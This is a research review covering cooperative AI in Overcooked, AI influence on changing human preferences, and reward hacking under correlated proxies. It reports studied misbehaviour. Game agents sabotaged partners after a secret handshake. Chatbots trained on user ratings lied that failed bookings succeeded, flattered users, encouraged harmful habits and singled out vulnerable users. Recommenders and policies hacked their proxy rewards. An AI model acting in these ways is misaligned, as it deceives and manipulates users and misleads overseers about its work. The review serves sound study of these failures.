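All 32 agents in such a population try to maximise the same score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, showed that an assistant trained with such agents can fail to help a person who wants something else. In one of their kitchens, onion soup and tomato soup score the same, but the tomatoes are further away. Every agent in the population learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the assistant added onions to it, and the mixture scored nothing.

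Yu and colleagues gave half of the training partners hidden reward functions. Each function assigns random weights to events such as picking up a tomato or putting a dish on a counter, and self-play then produces a partner that behaves accordingly. They proved that for any fixed human policy, there is a hidden reward function that can account for it. Armstrong and Mindermann had relied on much the same fact to show that behaviour doesn't reveal a person's reward. The fact is useful for training because the partner only has to behave like the person, so any reward function that produces the behaviour will do.

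Yu and colleagues tested their method with the human models from the 2019 study. These are the average scores over the two starting positions, with 20 points per soup:

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best previously published | 113 | 100 | 55 |
| Fictitious co-play, as Yu and colleagues implemented it | 243 | 161 | 94 |
| Population with a bonus for varied behaviour | 248 | 163 | 110 |
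| Hidden preferences | 259 | 160 | 107 |

Most of the improvement came from better implementation and training, and hidden preferences added little. But these kitchens have only onions, and the clones imitate a narrow range of human play. With a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot, the new assistant scored 278, while the other assistants scored 16 to 23.

Sixty volunteers also played with the assistants, and each of five groups played one layout. In the tomato kitchen, only the new assistant correctly added tomatoes to a pot that a person had started, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. In a kitchen with three kinds of order, it scored 383 with people, while the others scored 317 to 324.

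The assistant still maximises the game's score, though, whereas in an assistance game it would maximise the person's hidden reward. It helps someone who likes tomatoes because tomato soup also earns points. If onion soup were the only soup that earned points, the assistant would have no reason to help that person make tomato soup.

### Conventions and sabotage

Agents in a population can also differ in ways that don't affect how well they work together, such as taking different routes to the same pot. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore looked for conventions that don't work together. They trained the conventions one at a time, rewarding each new one for scoring well when paired with itself and badly when paired with the earlier convention it was most compatible with.

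Agents found a way to cheat. An agent could open the game with a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in a strange place. If its partner didn't respond correctly, it would sabotage the game, which made two nearly identical strategies look incompatible. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by adding games that begin with a random mixture of moves from matched and mismatched pairs and then switch, without notice, to ordinary self-play. A failed handshake no longer shows that cooperation has stopped paying. The full objective for a new convention π is

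J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_mix(π, π*),

where J is the expected score, π* is the most compatible earlier convention, and J_mix is the score in the mixed games after the switch. The weights α and β need care. In a simple test where two players try to land on the same spot on a line, agents trained with β = 0 stepped off the line in 16% of mismatched games, at a heavy cost. With β = 0.5 they never did. With β = 1 the new convention was too similar to the old one, and played identically in 24% of games.

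In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with an assistant trained on the resulting conventions, 2.48 with one trained without the mixed games, and 2.08 with a self-play assistant. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25. Surprisingly, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, the one plain self-play had found. But nobody followed any convention all the time, so the self-play assistant probably scored low because it couldn't cope when people departed from its routine.

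### New kitchens as well as new partners

Nearly all of this work trains a separate assistant for each kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have been written on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, and that only a handful involve training across different environments. In one of these, Jha and others came close to the experiment Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained a single self-play agent on many computer-generated kitchens, and it became better at working with new partners, including people. Variety in the kitchens can make up for some of the lack of human data, as Carroll and colleagues had conceded it might.

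Training in varied environments doesn't fully replace training with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal locations, an agent trained by self-play in varied environments earned about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners. Their method trains a population of agents across many kitchens, then trains the assistant with that population, also across many kitchens. Because this mixture is hard to learn from, the assistant also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's moves. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the assistant's scores with unfamiliar agents.

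The Zhang team's assistant had never trained on the five original layouts, but its average score was higher than those of assistants trained on each of them. In 100 other new kitchens, the assistants trained on only one layout failed. When tested with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the Zhang team's assistant again had the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other assistants.

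Other recent work changes the kitchens or partners used in training. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selects training kitchens automatically, and got better results with a human clone when it based the selection on the agents' scores instead of their estimated regret. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) uses a variety of deliberately imperfect partners. Its assistants generally scored lower with the 40 human participants than with other AI agents, partly because some people had little experience of the game. A high score doesn't always indicate coordination, since a fast assistant can do most of the cooking itself. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore uses kitchens where working alone is ineffective, with teams of two or three.

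Zhang and colleagues tested six assistants with people, but none had learned from human recordings, so their study doesn't settle whether such data would still help. It might, because a varied population of training partners contains many conventions but doesn't show how common each one is among people. If 80% of people go round a loop clockwise, an assistant with a good human model can expect that from the start and be right 80% of the time. An assistant whose training partners were evenly split between the two directions has to guess until it sees the person move.

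## 2024: human preferences that change and can be influenced

Every method so far assumes that θ stays fixed, even if the person hides it, acts on it badly or is still learning what it is. For example, a cook who likes tomatoes at the start of an Overcooked game still likes them at the end. This assumption hardly matters in a game that lasts a minute or two, but it is a strong one over months, because people's tastes, beliefs and moods change, and an assistant they talk to every day may be one of the causes.

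*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't follow both instructions. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

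### A decision problem in which the goal can move

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues defined the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has states, actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function for each θ in the set. The new part is the transition function,

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

which gives the probability of the person's next θ as well as the next state of the world. An action can now change what the person wants, just as it can move the stock from the cupboard to the counter.

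θ is also broader here than before. It stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", meaning any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how they would score an event. Informally, the reward function for θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if someone ran it on the person at that moment. Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows all these functions and how they change. This sets aside the whole problem of inference and leaves the question of what the assistant should do with the answer.

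Treating θ as part of the state makes the problem look like an ordinary MDP, but someone still has to decide which θ to use to score each event. People have opinions about what should happen to them when they are in a different frame of mind, so the θ a person has at one time can be used to score events at any time, including when their θ is different.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach. Calling one policy the best then means favoring some of the person's possible preferences over others.

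They define influence by comparison with an assistant that always does nothing. θ may still change under that assistant, partly by chance. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of θ values more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if all of its optimal policies influence the person. This definition includes side effects, so an assistant can have such an incentive even if its training doesn't directly reward changing θ.

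### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his natural state.

| Who is scoring | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

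Each version of Bob uses his own scores to judge every step, including the steps at which he is the other version. One version wants the system never to show the theories and the other wants it always to show them, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob scores each step using the preferences he has at that step, and the designer adds up the scores. Bob gives the first push −100, but by the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, so he gives each later push 100. Over H steps, pushing every time scores −100 + 100(H − 1), and leaving Bob alone scores 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three they are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. Pushing every time gives the higher total whenever H is greater than 2. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement have roughly this objective, because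 each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

Adding scores from different selves only makes sense if they all use the same scale, and reward learning doesn't guarantee that. A defender of the objective could say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, the natural Bob should score the first push far below −100, and lower still when the horizon is long. But the other Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and this back-and-forth would never end.

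Carroll and colleagues show how much this matters with an example of a person who has two possible selves, both of whom want the assistant to do nothing. The first self gives inaction a reward of 5 and influence 0, while the second gives them 25 and 20. Doing nothing for ten steps earns 50. But influence brings out the second self, who scores both actions higher, so the plan with the highest total reward is to influence the person at every step except the last. Neither self wants this plan, but it earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

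### The reluctant poet

If everything is scored by the person's initial preferences, the assistant gains nothing from a later self's approval, but this scoring can still lead it to change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to, and he will dislike the life once he is a poet.

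An assistant that maximises reward by the ambitious Derek's preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek scores each step at −10 once he is a poet. His preferences change as a side effect of becoming a poet, and the assistant gains nothing from the change. Replacing the −10 with any lower number would not alter the assistant's policy, so the best policy by a person's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad for the person they become.

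The same objective can also stop people from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories, and to win him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a patient who approves of unhealthy patterns of thought would similarly encourage those patterns, even if the patient was about to question them. Measuring the person's preferences again later may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will still want conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about whole societies, that systems tied to people's past preferences will increasingly differ from what people come to value.

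Carroll and colleagues illustrate both failures with an imagined player of the cooking game Overcooked, who cares about the score but also gets a bonus of θ for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate halves it. A soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who loves onions can collect more in bonuses. Suppose θ starts at 0, so the player gets a bonus only for plates. An assistant that maximises the moment-by-moment reward has a reason to block the plates until the player switches to onions and comes to like them. An assistant that maximises the initial reward has a reason to keep the player away from onions, even when adding one would raise the score. Carroll and colleagues reasoned through these cases and did not train either assistant.

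### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests keeping the horizon short, and a theorem in the same paper supports the worry about long ones. It covers problems with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, in which one particular action changes the person from the first to the second and nothing changes them back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run, with each step scored by the self of that moment. The condition is

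r̄(after the change) − max r̄(without the change) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies that never cause the change. If some policy meets this condition, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. The reason is that reaching the change has a limited cost, while the gain grows with every further step. If the change costs 1,000 and then gains 1 per step, it pays for itself after 1,000 steps. Bob falls outside the theorem, because he can change back, but the arithmetic works in the same way.

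Short horizons remove influence that takes many steps or brings reward slowly, but not influence that brings reward immediately, and they can hide the later harm it does. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. Suppose a clickbait story is worth 3 to a trusting reader and real news is worth 2, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and from then on every story is worth only 1. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait. A system that plans ten steps ahead shows news until the last step, for a total of 21, whereas opening with clickbait would total 12. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender find a way to build an addictive habit, which a one-step system couldn't plan.

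The incentive to influence a person can rise and then fall as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1, possible but not worthwhile from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and not worthwhile again from 16 onwards. A designer would have to know the details of the problem to find a safe horizon.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Some recommenders choose one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. If developers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues say real recommenders are messier than this, and nobody has yet studied how much that limits their influence.

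### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Changing the horizon doesn't settle which self should do the scoring, so Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises, on average | Reason to want it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ) | the self who lives through a moment should judge it | rewards turning people into selves who give higher scores |
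| Final reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H), where θ_H is the last θ | people often judge better in hindsight | ignores every earlier self, so it favours converting Bob even with one step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀) | a later self's approval earns nothing | causes lock-in, and can still change people, as with Derek |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ Pr(θₜ = θ under inaction) R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) | allows for changes that would have happened anyway | gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes Derek |
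| Constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural course of θ unchanged | rules out influence completely | may leave the assistant little or nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), one step at a time | the assistant can't plan to profit from influence | chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ*) for one chosen θ* | some selves are better judges than others | someone has to choose θ*, and the assistant may still move the person away from it |
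| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | no single sum: every self must rate the policy at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and no worse for the rest | makes no self worse off than without the assistant | often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues match existing methods to these objectives, though only under strong simplifying assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by long-run optimisation resembles the initial-reward objective, if giving demonstrations doesn't change the person. Methods that try to correct for people's biases resemble privileged reward. RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because people judge an answer after reading it and may have been swayed by it. It resembles myopic reward if each whole answer counts as a step.

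Under the constrained objective and the last one, the assistant leaves Bob and Derek alone and gives the reader real news, but an inactive assistant would do the same in all three cases. The last objective does allow some influence in another example, where Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. Such agreement is easy to arrange with three selves, but it gets harder with more because each self the person might become can veto a policy.

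### Experiments on influence

Concern that recommender systems might change users' preferences came before the general theory. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who picked items by the Boltzmann formula and whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a system could get more engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The researchers trained the recommenders with PPO.

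Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that shows random items as a stand-in for having no recommender, and called the resulting preference changes natural shifts. They scored each system's choices by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have had under random items. They trained the penalised systems on all three scores, weighted equally, and the other systems on the first score alone.

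| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement and drove users' tastes into one small region. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept the long-horizon system's users much closer to both reference points but reduced its engagement by about 30%. However, the sum is what the penalised systems were trained to maximise, so a high sum mostly shows that the training worked and doesn't show that users were better off. The researchers also deliberately built a world in which manipulation is rewarded.

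A real company can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers tested whether a neural network could infer them from past choices. They trained it on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories, each ten steps long. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics, but the method requires a model of how users choose given their preferences. When the researchers trained recommenders against this network instead of the simulated users, the penalised long-horizon system still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but for the unpenalised one, which most needed checking, it estimated 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

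Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved the question to chatbots. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that other language models simulated. The conversations had 128,000 different starting points in four settings:

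- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, rated the chat higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
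- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users willing to reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate answers.

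The remedies worked only in part. Adding safety data to the training set did little, even when it made up 75% of the set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to discouraging the trip, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on these tests.

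In three of the four settings, the model exploited what users already rewarded or couldn't see. Only the advice setting comes close to Bob's case, because the model's persuasion there changed what the user did and therefore how they rated the rest of the chat. Williams and colleagues optimised over one or two steps, so their results are good evidence that short horizons aren't safe. They provide little evidence about long horizons, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. The experiments involved no real users, but Williams and colleagues reply that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would give such feedback.

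A milder version soon happened in a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

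*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for a similar pressure in the training of Claude models, towards responses that could disempower users, for example by making a value judgement for them. The researchers generated several responses with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that a standard reward model scored highest, to imitate the effect of training against that model. Users' raw ratings had suggested a strong preference for disempowering responses. The reward model sometimes scored such a response highest when a better one was available, but it did not strongly favour them. The paper concludes that such training may not reliably reduce the problem if the ratings capture only momentary satisfaction.

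Unlike these experiments, some recent trials measured changes in real people's preferences. The largest, reported mainly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), ran for four weeks with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two kinds of voice, about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. A later analysis, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that people's preferences for emotional support from AI shifted even when they had not chosen to receive it. All nine groups used the chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of use but has no group without the chatbot to represent the inactive assistant.

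*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested deliberate persuasion on 53 people, 47 of whom also took part in a follow-up. Participants rated how immoral something was, and a chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above the midpoint and a stricter one if it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, so the study needed its comparison with a neutral chatbot, which discussed other subjects. It reports that brief conversations had lasting effects on participants' moral values. The study is small. It is evidence that chatbots can change people's values, but because the researchers told the chatbot which way to push, it doesn't test whether ordinary training gives chatbots an incentive to do so.

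### Objections and a reply

The definition of influence depends on what an inactive assistant would do, which is often unclear. A news feed, for example, has to show something. The 2022 study used random items to approximate the ideal of a user who could see and weigh all the available content. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat real news as inaction because a system based on users' votes would show it by default, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, switching to real news would count as influence. Carroll and colleagues respond that the idea is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be especially careful where inaction is hard to define.

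People also use some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, because they want to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on DR-MDPs and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. It therefore includes how people's judgements change in what a system must be aligned with, but notes that this target is undetermined until someone assumes which of the changing preferences should count. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes that developers record how users change over long periods and use the results as limits or feedback in training. This would provide data on how the systems affect people, but someone would still have to decide which changes are harmful.

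A third difficulty is that the formal model may not contain enough information to determine the right objective. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and thinks the trainer should have nudged her all along. Bob's example has the same rewards and transitions. Many people would side with the energised Diana but against the conspiracy-minded Bob, yet any rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat them alike. A more detailed model might record what makes the two cases different, but its designer would first need to know which details matter. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour doesn't determine a person's reward without a normative assumption. In Diana's case, the assistant needs a normative assumption even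 though it knows the reward of every self.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have one true reward function, which would mean that Diana's preferences never really change and her tiredness only distorts what she reports. They argue that even if such a function existed, it would make little practical difference, because nobody has a method that could recover it from biased and inconsistent feedback. The learned rewards would still appear to change, and the assistant would still have to choose among them.

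They nevertheless call themselves cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable, without a theory of which self's wishes should take priority. Societies also hold elections, despite proofs that no method of combining votes has every desirable property. On this view, designers should look for acceptable trade-offs even if no option is definitively best. Friendship is an imperfect comparison, because friends aren't trained on thousands of rated conversations to win approval, as Williams and colleagues' models were.

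## 2024: optimising a reward that is only correlated with the true one

Even if people's preferences never changed, the reward a system infers from them would be partly wrong. The model of human behaviour may be inaccurate, the data are limited, and the designer may have overlooked a hazard such as lava. These errors may hardly matter during ordinary behaviour, but a system that searches for the highest score tends to find the situations where they inflate its score most. Inverse reward design infers which true rewards could have led the designer to choose the proxy. *Correlated Proxies*, by three researchers at Berkeley, instead takes the proxy as given and works out how hard a system can optimise it before the true reward suffers.

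### What counts as reward hacking

One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed, which is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. However, a system that maximises average speed learns to stop a car on the ramp permanently. The cars behind it can never merge, so traffic on the highway stays fast while the drivers stuck on the ramp never finish their commutes.

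This is clearly reward hacking, but a general definition is harder to give. It has to exclude rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, even though maximising them leads to terrible outcomes. It also needs a threshold for how bad the outcome must be, since a mediocre result isn't obviously a hack. In 2022, Skalse and others tried to define proxies that would remain reliable under any amount of optimisation, and found that only rescaled versions of the true reward qualify.

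The Berkeley researchers solved both problems with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation coefficient is r, where r > 0, over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches, such as a car parked indefinitely on a ramp.

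The definition covers learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation r between the two rewards is at least 0.8.

### How much true reward a proxy gain guarantees

The next step is to measure how far a new policy moves from the reference policy. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends on each pair of state and action:

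μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}],

where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to 1, and a policy's average reward is the reward of each pair weighted by its share. If μ₀ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ₀)² / μ₀,

summed over all pairs. Dividing by μ₀ makes extra time in rare situations expensive. For example, a policy that keeps to half of what the reference policy does, in the same proportions, has a divergence of 1. One that keeps to a fifth of it has a divergence of 4. If the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

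Now rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + error.

Under the reference policy the error averages 0, is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Under the new policy it may average something else, and this is how the proxy misleads. The new average is the sum of error × (μ_π − μ₀) over all pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can be at most the error's standard deviation times the square root of the divergence, or √((1 − r²)χ²). Subtracting this from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the guarantee:

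true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 1. With a divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward could fall despite the same proxy gain.

A lower r makes a positive guarantee harder to get, despite the division by r. The guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain divided by √χ² is greater than √(1 − r²), and this ratio can never be more than 1. The ratio has to exceed 0.6 at r = 0.8 and 0.95 at r = 0.3, so in the second case nearly all of the change in behaviour must go into raising the proxy.

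The guarantee suggests training a system to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of 0, so a system that maximises this objective exactly can't do worse than the reference policy, though it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, the researchers constructed problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee, and others in which maximising the guarantee leads to the best possible policy.

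### Estimating the divergence

Large environments have too many states and actions to list, so the researchers estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a neural network trained to tell whether a state-action pair came from the current policy or the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = log(μ_π/μ₀), the logarithm of how many times more often the current policy visits that pair than the reference policy does. The divergence is then the average of eᵈ − 1 over the pairs the current policy visits.

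Training alternates between updating the discriminator on fresh samples from both policies and using PPO to improve the current policy. PPO uses an adjusted reward, the proxy minus (λ/√χ²)eᵈ. The penalty for something the current policy does ten times as often as the reference policy is ten times the penalty for something both policies do equally often. The researchers call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

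RLHF usually has a penalty too, but it differs in two ways. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages d instead of eᵈ, so behaviour that has become 100 times more common counts as 4.6 instead of 100. It also compares the probabilities of actions and ignores the states they lead to. The second difference doesn't matter for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

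A small change in action probabilities can make a large difference over many steps. In the blood-sugar simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The researchers proved that no penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities can rule out hacking in general. In their proof, the reference policy leaves a good state for a bad one with a small probability at each step and can't return. If that probability is 1% and the new policy's is 2%, the KL divergence between their choices in the good state is only 0.004. But with γ = 0.99, the share of time spent in the good state falls from 50% to 33%.

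### Five tests

The researchers compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment and flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | Action penalty (KL / χ²) | Occupancy penalty (KL / χ²) | Trained on the true reward |
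|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: rewards speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 / −1.29 | −1.25 / −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns: leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 / −12.29 | −10.24 / −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose: puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 / −74.8 | −48.9 / −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot: small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 / 16.94 | equivalent to the action penalty | not tested |
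| Watering tomatoes: pays for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 / 6.24 | 7.07 / 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended well below the reference. The occupancy figures are for the better of two versions, one comparing states and actions and the other only states. In traffic, the action penalties did nearly as well as the best occupancy penalty and far better than the states-only χ² version, which scored −2.18. In the pandemic and glucose tests, the action penalties did not really improve on the reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible gain for glucose but only about a fifth of it for the pandemic.

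The two chatbot methods differed only in the choice of divergence. In comparisons judged by a separate language model, the χ² chatbots' answers beat the reference model's 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the run. The KL chatbots' answers did so 12% to 54% of the time, a wider range because one run ended in reward hacking. The "true" reward in this test was a reward model, and the researchers didn't train on it because they found that a policy could hack it too.

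These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. A real designer can't do that. In the traffic test, a quarter of the best strength led to a score of −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Too strong a penalty also failed in one case, the glucose test. At the highest strength, the trained policy should in theory have stayed close to the reference policy, but it scored −113.3, far below the reference policy's −72.6. The theoretical guarantee assumes an exact divergence and perfect optimisation, and the experiment probably had neither.

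### Planning for the worst true reward

A later paper starts from the fact that many true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They found a formula for that worst case, again in standard deviations:

worst true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

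It amounts to splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. One part is r times the proxy, whose gain the system can measure, and only the remainder is uncertain. The proxy gain also accounts for some of the divergence, which leaves less for the remainder to exploit. For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| Divergence | Original guarantee | Exact worst case |
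|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new formula gives a better estimate of the gain, but the two formulas always change sign at the same divergence, so they certify the same policies as safe from hacking. Training with them can still lead to different policies, because they rank the candidate policies differently.

Liu and colleagues also found that the original method's discriminator got too few updates to learn the ratio well. As a result, the policy still visited situations the reference policy never visits, where the divergence should be infinite. They trained the discriminator for longer and ran both methods in all five environments. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table, because even the reference policies scored differently. The worst cases below are in standard deviations relative to the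 reference policy and exclude situations it never visited.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Robust method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
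| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

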